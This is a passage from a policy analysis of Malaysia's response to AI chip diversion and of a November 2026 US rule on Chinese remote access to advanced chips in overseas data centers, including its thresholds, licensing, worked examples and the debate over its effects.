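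The government has also proposed changes to the act that would make prosecutions easier. *Malaysia*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes provisions that would recognize technical officers as expert witnesses, let them testify from documents without testing the goods, and make digital records admissible in court. More agencies, including the marine department and the civil aviation authority, would gain enforcement powers. These changes would help with a case like the airport seizure, but they would not extend the act to rentals.

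### What the government did in November 2026

News reports about Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, raised questions about the rule's limits. On November 10, Johari said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because no foreign authority had supplied credible evidence or made a formal request. Two days later, he said that if the company had bought chips for its own use in data centers, "then I cannot see what law that we need to use". On November 13, his ministry said it was checking with customs whether any of the chips had left the country and had not cleared anyone. By November 19, Reuters was reporting that Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

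Johari's remark about the law was embarrassing but largely accurate. Malaysian export law gave him grounds to investigate Speedmatrix if it had shipped servers abroad, but not if it had kept them in Johor and rented them to Alibaba. He made the same distinction when he said that chips under US restrictions had to come into Malaysia for domestic use and not for re-export. By that standard, a server in Johor counts as domestic even if all its users are in China.

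#### A law to monitor data centers

On November 12 Johari also said the government was considering a law to monitor data centers, including their use of advanced AI chips. Companies planning a data center would have to disclose its operator, its location and how many chips they were bringing in.

Malaysia has no license requirement that would record each chip's arrival, so its officials have no reliable starting figure to compare with what is in a building now. A register of this kind would provide one, and an inspector could then discover that servers were missing without waiting for another country to supply evidence.

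Johari did not mention customers among the information the government wanted, so the register might leave out who uses the chips. It could also miss older sites if it covered only new applicants. According to The Business Times, 55 of the 117 data centers Malaysia has approved are already operating. The government has not made clear whether the chip rules would become part of the data-center bill that the economy ministry is preparing.

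#### Instructions to operators

After the US announced its new rule on November 16, Johari told data-center companies to comply with it. He promised to inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements once Washington communicated them. Malaysia first wanted to know how licensing would work and what the rule meant for data-center services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026); those services include the whole rental business.

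On November 24, the day after the US blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia said, according to Tan, that its investment agency, MIDA, would advise every operator not to host the seven companies, lease space to them or provide them services. This was the first Malaysian measure in the dispute to affect servers that stay in the country.

MIDA's advice was not a legal ban, so an operator that ignored it would not automatically break Malaysian law. But MIDA also handles investment incentives, and an operator that kept serving a blacklisted company would risk its own supply of American chips, so most will probably follow the advice. In effect, Malaysia was already treating companies on the Entity List as the unratified trade agreement would require.

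### Neutral or late?

The government defends its neutrality partly on legal grounds. MITI says that Malaysia acts under its own laws and in its own interests, and that the trade agreement does not oblige it to follow US sanctions. Johari has asked accusers for shipping records, saying, "We cannot simply accuse." Anwar said more generally, "Ours is a trading nation; we welcome investments."

Siding fully with either the United States or China would put a large amount of Malaysian trade or investment at risk. Malaysia exported 198.65 billion ringgit of goods to the United States in 2024, more than to any other country. Data centers made up 43.9% of approved investment in the first half of 2026, and industry sources told Teoh that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Domestic critics have called the trade agreement a surrender to Washington. Tengku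 Zafrul Aziz, then the trade minister, answered in parliament that dealing with the world's largest economy was a "geopolitical reality".

The criticism that Malaysia acted late is strongest for physical shipments. Its rule came 33 months after the first US chip controls and 20 months after the headquarters rule, and could not affect chips that had already left. Sixteen months later, the trade ministry was still asking customs whether chips from a well-known buyer had gone abroad. Neutrality doesn't explain that delay, because a country can refuse to enforce American policy and still track what passes through its airports. A register of imported chips would have let Malaysia check the allegations itself.

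The charge is much weaker for rentals. The US government knew about them for years and left them legal, so Malaysia had little reason to forbid its own companies a business that was also open to American companies. Malaysia could still have asked data centers to keep customer records. That would have cost the industry little, and officials would now know which projects depend on Chinese tenants.

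## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access and five countries

Unlike Malaysia's permit rule, a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts chips that stay in Johor. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced AI chips to any data center abroad that will give Chinese companies more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power, about as much as 760 H100s provide. ByteDance's planned Aolani cluster in Malaysia would have more than 100 times that much computing power.

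The rule also requires a license for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customers are, unless the recipient is American. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and tightens checks on factories that make or package advanced chips for designers in countries under a license requirement, so that a Chinese company can't easily get chips made through a design firm in Singapore.

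### Renting to Chinese companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a license when a supplier has "knowledge" that a data center will provide "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The requirement also covers Hong Kong companies.

This part of the rule depends on where the customer's headquarters or parent is, whether the data center is in Johor or Frankfurt. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company counts as Chinese, but a Singapore company with a Chinese founder does not, unless its headquarters or parent is in China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly describes this part as covering data centers in embargoed countries.

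The license requirement still applies to the hardware. BIS has not declared renting out computing power an export, and Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule narrows the agency's old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it. Data centers in the United States therefore appear to fall outside the rule, because installing a chip there isn't an export. A Chinese company that loses its servers in Johor could apparently rent the same model of chip in Texas.

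#### Changes after the sale

The rule continues to apply after the chips are sold. If a data center starts giving Chinese companies more access than the threshold allows, whoever makes the transfer, such as its owner or operator, needs a license. BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, which in US export law includes a change in an item's use or user within one foreign country, even if the item never moves. Without this provision, a Malaysian firm could avoid the rule by buying chips for local customers and signing a Chinese one a month later.

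Morrison Foerster points out that the restriction applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale, such as a company that buys used servers in Kuala Lumpur. Building the chips into a foreign product doesn't remove the restriction either. US export rules often ignore a small share of American content in foreign-made goods, but BIS has removed that allowance here.

#### Indirect access and linked sites

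The rule covers "indirect" access, which includes access through a middleman. If a Johor firm rents 1,000 H100s to a Singapore reseller, which rents them to a company in Shanghai, the Johor firm is supplying a Chinese company indirectly. The rule also covers computing power provided "for" such a company. That probably includes a contractor in Singapore that trains a model for a Chinese client and sends it the finished file, even though only the contractor logs in.

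Owners can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings. BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Ordinary cloud regions are often built this way, with several zones that can take over from one another. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

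#### Licenses, exceptions and existing customers

BIS will review applications case by case. A Chinese company that wants to own the same chips in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial, so renting remains easier, at least under the rule as written.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The agency is mainly worried about Chinese companies training and running advanced models that could help with weapons, cyber-espionage or disinformation.

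Data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access above the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests the main penalty for existing services is losing access to new chips rather than an automatic fine, though that loss would still be severe for a company that rents out computing power.

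The 90 days don't cover new purchases. Suppliers have needed licenses for those since November 19, with a conditional 30-day grace period for some shipments already on their way.

### How many chips reach the threshold

The threshold is a total, so the calculation divides it by the TPP of one chip:

> H100: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 759.5, so 760 chips exceed it
>
> B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333.3, so 334 chips exceed it

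760 H100s fill 95 servers with eight chips each. The B200s would require 42 such servers or five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Four racks hold 288 chips, which is below the threshold. Because the TPP figures are rounded, an operator close to the limit would have to use the manufacturer's exact ratings.

This is a small amount of equipment by Johor's standards. At the earlier estimates of 1.4 kilowatts per H100 and 2 kilowatts per B200, it needs 0.7 to 1.1 megawatts of IT power, at most about a thousandth of the state's operating capacity. It would cost roughly $14 million to $23 million, at $30,000 per H100 and the prices Indosat paid for B200s.

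Each of the best-documented rentals in the region would be above the limit:

| Rental | Chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Beijing developer in Malaysia, 2025 | About 2,400, assumed to be H100s | 38 million | 3 |
| INF Tech in Jakarta | 2,304 B200s | 83 million | 7 |
| ByteDance's planned Aolani cluster | About 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 |

Without a license, a Chinese company could still use a cluster just below the threshold. INF Tech's cluster would take about four months to match outside estimates of the computing used for GPT-4, so this smaller cluster would take more than two years. That is too slow for training a leading model, but the company could still do research, adapt an existing model, or serve a modest number of users.

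TPP measures speed, not time, so the length of a rental doesn't seem to matter. A customer who rents 800 H100s for a weekend would exceed the limit, and so would one who keeps them for five years. The limit also gets tighter in practice with each generation of hardware, because it takes fewer of the faster chips to reach it.

It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of a data center's Chinese customers together. BIS writes of significant volumes of computing power going to "companies", in the plural, and the safest reading is that all the customers count together. Ten customers with 100 H100s each would then exceed the threshold, although none of them comes close alone. Wiley's summary refers to computing power provided to "an entity", which could mean that each customer has a separate limit. Under that reading, a provider could serve many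 small Chinese companies without a license.

### Five countries with a higher risk of diversion

The second part of the rule depends on where the chips are going. BIS justifies it by citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in the five countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

The known cases give BIS some basis for its choice. Besides the prosecutions and seizures in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, there was a raid in Indonesia. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that officials raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary earlier in the year and found unused server racks with the AI chips missing. This suggests that the chips were never installed there, but it doesn't establish where they were, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

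The US now requires a license even if no Chinese company is involved. YTL would need one to buy more chips for its Malaysian language model, and so would a Thai hospital that wanted its own AI servers. The requirement also covers transfers within each country, such as a sale from one Malaysian firm to another.

The exception covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. It depends on monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Morrison Foerster says the party that exports or transfers the chips must file them. An American cloud company that puts its own servers in a Chinese-linked operator's building would apparently qualify, because it receives the chips and the operator supplies only space, power and cooling.

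But this exception applies only to the license for the five countries. An American company that rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers needs a license under the first part, just as a Malaysian company does. Reports of Oracle's and ByteDance's work with DayOne suggest that Oracle might own chips in Johor that ByteDance uses for training. If so, Oracle's American headquarters would not exempt that service from the first part.

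BIS also threatens host governments. It plans to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and will consider import restrictions, new license requirements, a lower standing in the US export-control system and Entity List designations for people and companies involved. Restrictions on exports to the United States could hurt Malaysia far more than a shortage of chips, so the Malaysian government has a strong reason to check on data centers that its own export law doesn't cover.

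### Three sites in Johor

Three hypothetical data centers show how the two parts work together. The first is an American company's cloud region with 10,000 B200s. The second is a cluster of 2,000 H100s that a Malaysian firm has rented to a Shanghai AI developer since 2025. In the third, another Malaysian firm rents 1,500 H100s to a Chinese video app, which uses them only to choose what each viewer sees next.

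| Site | License to bring in more chips? | License to keep serving Chinese customers? |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud region | No, if the supplier files reports and Chinese use stays below the threshold | Only above the threshold |
| Training cluster | Yes | Yes, by February 17, 2027 |
| Video recommendations | Yes | No, while the app uses them only for recommendations |

Suppose several Chinese game companies use 200 of the American region's B200s. Their total is 200 × 36,000, or 7.2 million TPP, so the owner needs no license. If another Chinese customer then asks for 150 more, the total would rise to 12.6 million, and the owner would have to refuse part of the order or apply for a license. Moving some of the work to its second zone in Johor wouldn't help if the zones are linked.

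The training cluster's 2,000 H100s provide 15,800 TPP each, or 31.6 million TPP in total. Without a license, the Malaysian firm could keep serving Chinese customers with at most 759 of them and would have to find other customers for the remaining 1,241.

The video service is nearly twice the threshold, at 23.7 million TPP, but the recommender exception covers it as long as the chips are used for recommendations. If the app's engineers used 800 of the chips to train a chatbot, the exception wouldn't cover those 12.6 million TPP. The owner would need a license but might not notice the change. Electricity use would give the owner some evidence, though weak, because a large training job tends to keep many chips busy for weeks, while the load from video recommendations rises and falls with viewing.

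The owner would also need a license to replace its H100s with newer chips, because the recommender exception applies only to the first part of the rule and the firm is Malaysian.

### What lawyers and officials dispute

#### Past rentals

Morrison Foerster considers the statements about past rentals contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with the letters from 2009 and 2014 in which BIS treated computing capacity as a service.

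The 90-day period also suggests that ordinary rentals were legal. BIS is letting data centers apply for permission to continue "providing these services", and it would be odd to give several more months to a business that had been illegal all along. But the period doesn't excuse any earlier violations, and BIS could still challenge clusters built for one Chinese tenant.

A data center owner that applies for a license presumably has to describe its existing service to the same agency that could penalize it for that service. If it doesn't apply, it has to drop the customer or risk its supply of chips. Firms whose Chinese customers rent a small share of a large cluster risk little by applying. A firm like Speedmatrix, which reportedly took large prepayments from one Chinese customer, would have much more to explain.

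#### How far "knowledge" reaches

The license requirement depends on what a supplier knows at the time of the transaction. Under US export law, officials can infer that a supplier knew the facts if it deliberately avoided learning them.

A server maker might receive an order for 2,000 B200s from a new Malaysian firm that names no customers. Even if half of Malaysia's capacity serves Chinese customers, a one-in-two chance is probably not the "high probability" the definition requires. It might be high enough if the firm also has a director from Shanghai, a Chinese deposit and a data center whose other tenants are Chinese. The server maker needs a license for Malaysia in any case, so the question matters most for sales to American buyers and for sales elsewhere in the world, where the first part may be the only reason to apply.

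BIS expects data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. An operator that supplies only a building has a contract with the compute-rental firm, not with that firm's customers, and may have no right to see their names. The rule lists the operator among those who may need a license for a change of use. But it is doubtful that an operator makes a "transfer" when its tenant signs a new customer, since the operator neither owns the chips nor controls the logins. Many operators will probably write customer checks into their leases anyway.

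#### Can BIS process the licenses?

The rule gives existing services 90 days to obtain a license, not just to apply for one. US regulations allow the government up to 90 days to decide an ordinary license application, and time officials spend waiting for more information may not count toward that limit. Even a firm that applied on the first day might therefore not have an answer by the deadline, and one that spent December tracing its customers' owners before applying would have less time to get one.

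Reviewing license applications could be a heavy workload for BIS. Malaysia alone has 55 operating data centers, and one building may contain several firms that each need a license. Officials from other departments, including Defense and State, normally review sensitive applications too. BIS can reduce the burden by letting one license cover many shipments, and ordinary customers such as banks should be easy to assess. But a new shipment cannot go ahead while its application is pending. How strict the rule is in practice will therefore depend heavily on staffing and on which applications BIS reviews first.

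#### Who wrote it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

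Before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process as saying that Commerce was finishing such a rule, which complicates the official account. The simplest explanation for both accounts is that Commerce had a draft and the Treasury and the council rewrote or replaced it. Treasury Secretary Bessent was already complaining publicly about Commerce's handling of Megaspeed. The rule also came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head. His resignation put every agency involved under pressure to act.

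The statement probably has little effect on the rule's legal force, because BIS issued the rule under its own authority. Johnson reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put the 132-page rule into effect without asking for comments first. That law also shields export controls from most court review. The statement does create a practical problem of interpretation, because companies normally ask BIS what an unclear phrase means, and its staff now have to explain and apply a text that their own agency has publicly attributed to others.

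### The first effects

Lenders reacted before the rule existed. On November 13, when companies were expecting new controls, banking executives told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centers in Malaysia had stopped. They expected delays of up to six months, until the US government clarified its position. "If the GPUs can't come in, you can't even offer any compute," one investment banker said of the AI chips. The same banker warned that no lender would finance a company under US investigation.

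These are estimates from unnamed bankers, and the Megaspeed scandal was also scaring investors that week, so the rule can't account for the whole pause. Bloomberg later identified $7.8 billion of delayed loans, which is firmer evidence because those projects had Chinese tenants and the report came after the rule. Lenders may return once the first licenses show what BIS will approve.

YTL Power's shareholders were nervous too, and the company lost an eighth of its market value, or 5.5 billion ringgit, in the four days from November 10. An investment analyst told Teoh that if Megaspeed accounted for much of YTL's capacity, there would be questions about replacing the customer and enforcing its contracts.

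Those questions now apply to many more deals. When a US license requirement prevents a compute-rental firm from serving its Chinese customer, who bears the loss depends on what they agreed about changes in the law:

- The customer may want its money back if it paid in advance, as Alibaba's subsidiary reportedly did.
- The firm may still owe its lender for chips that no longer earn anything.
- The firm may also owe its operator years of rent, since the lease is for space and power, which the operator can still supply.

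A court in Malaysia or Singapore would not necessarily excuse a party from a contract because US law had changed. It would look first at the wording of the contract, and many of these contracts were signed when ordinary rentals needed no license. Operators that lease directly to ByteDance or Alibaba are safer, because those tenants can keep ordinary servers in the same buildings without a license.

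Supply also tightened. Nvidia reportedly halted server shipments to the region, which makes sense because it could be liable for a shipment it misjudged, but the halt also affects customers with no Chinese business.

#### Replies from governments and industry

Singapore responded on the day the rule came out, defending its reputation more than promising to enforce the rule. In a statement that Ang quotes, the government called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it does not condone companies that use their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. It was talking to US officials about the details and to affected companies about the impact.

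Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, sounded more accommodating. She told CNBC that her government was prepared for the rule, did not want Thailand to become a hub for transshipping goods from the United States to China, and would look more closely at data centers.

John Moolenaar, the Republican congressman who chairs the Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule was an important step in protecting America's lead in AI.

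Operators have been more cautious. "It's still an interim rule," Serene Nah, Asia-Pacific head of the American operator Digital Realty, said on November 17. BIS could still change the rule, and companies can send comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key subjects of those comments. A higher threshold would help small rental firms most, while a narrower definition of linked sites would help large cloud companies.

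The rule is already in force, and the deadline for existing services comes 29 days after comments close. BIS is unlikely to read the comments and publish a revised rule in that time. Under the present text, data centers with large Chinese customers will have to apply for a license, reduce the service or end it.

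## Does tightening the controls help or backfire?

The November 2026 rule helps US policy if it leaves Chinese AI developers with less computing power than they would otherwise have. It backfires if they get nearly as much from sources the US can't watch or cut off, while the rule hurts American companies and Southeast Asian hosts. For the next two or three years the evidence favors the rule's supporters, because Chinese factories can't soon replace the rented chips and the rule applies in every country outside the US. The critics have a stronger case about the longer term, and about the separate license requirement for the five countries.

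### The case for tightening

Supporters of tighter controls think the old rules contradicted themselves. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, told Congress that the rules let China "access our tech through the cloud", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, said America's best AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access directly. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The Senate has not passed it.

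*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Noah Tan, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) sets out the arguments on both sides. The security argument is that Chinese customers can rent the same chips that the Pentagon uses for automated targeting projects. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in other countries. People can use a data center in Johor to train a model or analyze intelligence, though a weapon on a battlefield can't depend on one.

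Supporters also want to protect American AI companies. A Chinese rival that trains on rented Blackwell chips could match American models sooner, perhaps at lower cost, and take some of those companies' customers.

The rule may also give Washington more to bargain with. Since January 2026, Chinese companies have had a chance of getting a license for Nvidia's H200, but a license is less attractive to a company that can rent faster chips in Malaysia. Without the rentals, the license is more valuable, so the US can ask for more in return.

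The controls are also easier to enforce against large clusters than small ones. Epoch AI could estimate the size of DayOne's Johor campus from satellite images, and a site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs a grid connection that the host government knows about. Investigators would still have to find out who uses the chips.

### The case against

Nvidia argues that customers who can't get American chips will learn to use someone else's. Peddie's *Just say no to Huawei Ascend* reports that Jensen Huang warned in 2025 that too much restriction would help competitors like Huawei. Developers write much of their AI software for Nvidia's chips, and adapting it to other chips takes work. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Johor therefore has a reason to keep using them, but once its engineers have rewritten its software for Huawei's chips, Nvidia may never win the company back.

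The immediate loss of sales is a weaker argument against tightening the controls. ByteDance's planned Aolani cluster would cost about $2.5 billion, a little over 1% of Nvidia's revenue of $216 billion in the year to January 2026. Nvidia would lose no revenue if another customer bought the same chips.

Charles Mok, a technology-policy researcher, argued in The Diplomat that broad limits could push legitimate users outside China toward Chinese suppliers. According to Gear Live, a technology site, critics think controls can only move demand for compute elsewhere.

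Another objection is timing. Tan writes that Washington can cut off rentals only once, so doing it early could use up the threat for a small gain. It would also give Beijing another reason to develop its own chip industry faster.

China could retaliate too. When the US extended its export controls in 2025 to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms on its restricted list, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. China makes 93% of the world's rare-earth magnets, which American weapons makers need. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year. The day after the new rule came out, China's commerce ministry again promised countermeasures if the US persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

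Retaliation alone would not give Chinese developers any computing power, but it could lead the US to trade the rule away. Garcia Herrero expects much to depend on talks before the truce ends on January 10, 2027.

Some critics would rather keep Chinese developers on chips that the US can observe. American law lets intelligence agencies collect information about foreigners from US cloud providers. The providers generally say they don't monitor customers' work, but they are technically able to. This argument is good for rentals from American companies but much weaker for a cluster owned by a Malaysian firm. That firm could lose its chip supply if it misbehaved, but it has no general duty to answer US intelligence agencies' requests for information.

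Southeast Asian governments mostly object to having to choose between the United States and China. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on December 1 that he would accept US conditions on American companies' exports of chips made in Malaysia, but not similar limits on Chinese companies. He had raised the matter with President Trump in Manila, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His examples were about making chips rather than renting them out, so he did not quite reject the remote-access rule, which his trade minister had already told operators to obey.

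Wessner (2026) takes a middle position in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*. He argues that controls can delay China's progress but can't secure a lasting American lead, so the US should combine narrow restrictions with investment in its own innovation. Supporters of tighter controls could accept most of this and still think a delay of a few years outweighs the drawbacks.

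### How much do Chinese developers depend on rented chips?

Rented chips make up 36% of China's AI computing power by ChinaTalk's central estimate and 23% by the Institute for Progress's. About two-thirds of the rental demand is in Southeast Asia. The possible loss therefore depends on both the estimate and the licenses that BIS grants:

| What Chinese companies lose | Share of their total, from ChinaTalk's estimate | Share of their total, from the Institute for Progress's estimate |
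|---|---|---|
| All chips rented abroad | 36% | 23% |
| All chips rented in Southeast Asia | 24% | 15% |
| Half of those in Southeast Asia | 12% | 8% |

Training would probably suffer more than these shares suggest. According to Tan, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. People in the industry told the Chinese magazine Caijing that many companies train models abroad and run them on less powerful chips at home (article carried by 华尔街见闻).

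In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, said that Moonshot AI, one of China's best-known developers, had trained models on a cluster of Nvidia's GB300 systems in Thailand to get around US controls. China's foreign ministry replied that the country's AI progress came from self-reliance and openness, and accused the US of politicizing technology and trade. Renting the systems in Thailand would probably have been legal at the time. If Kratsios is right, a single foreign cluster helped produce a leading model, although it would be a small part of China's total computing power.

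Tan notes that a smaller customer, INF Tech, had 2,300 chips in Jakarta, which were enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. The rule's benefit to the US therefore comes mainly from a few very large rentals.

Computing power was already short in China when the rule came out. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes reports from Chinese users in November that DeepSeek had cut off long conversations and set daily limits for people who don't pay. The rule is unlikely to have caused this, since data centers with existing Chinese customers have until February to get a license. But because of the shortage, a company that moved its training back to China would have to take chips from other uses.

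### How fast can Chinese chipmakers fill the gap?

Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would need years to replace the rented chips. The Institute for Progress's forecast for its 2026 output works out to about 155,000 to 400,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's central estimate of rentals is 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, so replacing them would take:

> At the high estimate: 1,026,000 ÷ 400,000 ≈ 2.6 years of output
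>
> At the low estimate: 1,026,000 ÷ 155,000 ≈ 6.6 years of output

Huawei will probably make more chips each year, and China has other suppliers. But the calculation assumes that every chip replaces a rented one, even though Chinese companies already want more chips than they can get.

The Chinese chips are also less powerful. A developer needs between 2.2 and 4 of the leading Huawei or Cambricon chips to match one H100, along with more cables and space. Garcia Herrero adds that AI chips compete with phone and car chips for limited capacity at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

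Tighter controls may not speed up China's chip industry as much as critics fear, because Beijing was already pushing hard for Chinese chips while the rentals were legal. In November 2025 it ordered state-funded data centers to stop buying or using foreign AI chips, according to *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025) from FDD, an American think tank. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, finds that offering H200s did not appear to change the policy. If selling China better chips doesn't slow its drive for self-sufficiency, renting them out probably doesn't slow it much.

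Private companies are a partial exception. ByteDance's rentals show that it prefers Nvidia, and losing those rentals would make it a more committed customer for Huawei. Its engineers would also help improve Huawei's software. But Huawei is limited mainly by how many chips it can get made, so new orders can't increase its output quickly. The orders will matter more after new factories open. Senate bills are meant to delay those openings by making the Netherlands and Japan match US limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

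In the meantime, American policy on the H200 works against the rule. A Chinese company that loses its servers in Johor can apply for H200s to use at home, and IST says such sales help Chinese developers make up for their shortage in the short term. How much computing power the company recovers will depend on BIS, which caps sales, and on Beijing, which has been lukewarm about the chips and can block imports. The US could end up replacing computing power in Malaysia, where it could still cut off a customer's supply of new chips, with computing power in Shanghai, where it has almost no control.

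### Would Southeast Asia turn to Chinese hardware?

Southeast Asian data centers have little chance of replacing Nvidia chips with Chinese ones soon. Tan describes a severe shortage of Chinese AI chips for export. A Chinese company could put Huawei chips in a Johor building it already leases, but those chips would then be unavailable in China, where they are scarcer. That would make sense mainly for serving users outside China.

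Using Huawei's chips also carries a legal risk. In May 2025 the US warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls. Peddie thought Huawei's limited production might matter more than the warning, but an operator that also wants Nvidia chips has good reason to avoid a dispute with BIS.

Host governments have strong reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. According to Mustaffa, the US was Malaysia's largest source of foreign investment in the first nine months of 2026, at about 60 billion ringgit, compared with about 38 billion each from China and Singapore. Anwar told parliament that Malaysia had "no other choice" but to work within the American conditions if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

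Mok's argument is more convincing for the five-country license requirement, because that rule affects ordinary local customers. A Thai hospital or an Indonesian bank with no Chinese connections may now wait months for servers while its supplier seeks a license. Chinese cloud companies already have more zones in the region than their main American rivals, and a customer that only needs to run a small model could switch to a Chinese provider that offers AI without anyone building a new data center.

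Switching could become more common over time. Tan cites a forecast that the market for rented data-center space will grow 42% faster in Southeast Asia than in the rest of the world over the next five to seven years. If Huawei has chips to spare by then, governments that remember waiting for American licenses may want a second supplier. This is a real drawback of the rule, but it depends on how BIS treats customers in the five countries, not on whether it restricts Chinese customers.

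### Where the demand can go

Buyers used gaps in earlier rules. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* cites an industry source's estimate, given to Reuters, that companies with Chinese links may have obtained hundreds of thousands of advanced chips outside China while the status of the headquarters rule was unclear. BIS clarified it in May 2026. The estimate comes from one unnamed person, but even its low end would be several times the size of the planned Aolani cluster.

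Chinese companies had started looking beyond Southeast Asia before November 2026. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s at a Japanese cloud company. A rule limited to Malaysia and its neighbors would have sent more customers to Japan. But the November rule covers large Chinese customers everywhere outside the US, and those chips provide about 540 million TPP, 45 times its threshold. Garcia Herrero reports that deals in Japan are already under review and that the rule may also affect ByteDance's data centers in Finland.

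That leaves fewer places for the demand to go:

| Destination | Does the new rule stop it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Large sites in other countries | Yes, without a license | BIS approval |
| Data centers in the United States | Apparently not | Fear of US surveillance and of a new law |
| Small, separate sites abroad | Not if each stays below the threshold | Too small to train leading models |
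| H200s in China | No, they need a different license | US sales cap and Beijing's approval |
| Smuggled chips in China | Older controls already forbid it | Risk, price and repairs |

The rule's oddest gap is that it apparently doesn't cover chips installed in the United States. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the US. Lawler's bill would cover data centers in the US and abroad. Until it passes, the rule may move some Chinese training to the US, which would defeat the aim of denying China computing power but would please those who want to monitor how China uses it.

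AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train models at home and serve users from abroad, the reverse of their recent habit. The firm may expect this because serving users is easier to split among small sites than training is. Developers would then lose the faster chips for training, which benefits most from them.

#### Could smuggling replace rentals?

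Smuggling was already large while renting chips was legal. SemiAnalysis says, based on its data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. At the earlier estimate of 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that is about 1.1 million chips, well above the central estimates from ChinaTalk and Epoch AI. If the figure is right, legal rentals did not keep smuggling small, so the critics can't assume that ending rentals will cause an equally large increase in smuggling.

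Smuggling is still likely to increase somewhat, because a developer that can't rent chips has more reason to pay a smuggler's price, and higher prices attract more sellers. Smuggled chips are worse for US policy than rented ones because the buyer keeps them for years and no one else can turn them off.

A cluster like Aolani's would be hard to build from smuggled hardware. Each of its 500 racks would weigh more than a ton and need liquid cooling, and the owner would have to keep them running without Nvidia's support. Smuggling could replace some of the capacity that Chinese customers rent, especially on eight-chip servers, but probably not most of it within a year or two.

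Much of the demand is on hold for now. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule came out. At $3 an hour per chip, that amount would rent about 96,000 B200s for five years. A former manager of a Malaysian data-center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity signed for future use in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Delayed deals can restart if BIS grants licenses, so neither figure measures a permanent loss.

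### Why the gap between models can't settle the argument

The best Chinese models have come close to the best American ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, approached and in some tests surpassed leading closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 华尔街见闻. Critics of the controls can take this as proof that they have failed, while supporters can answer that Chinese developers caught up by renting the chips the controls were supposed to deny them.

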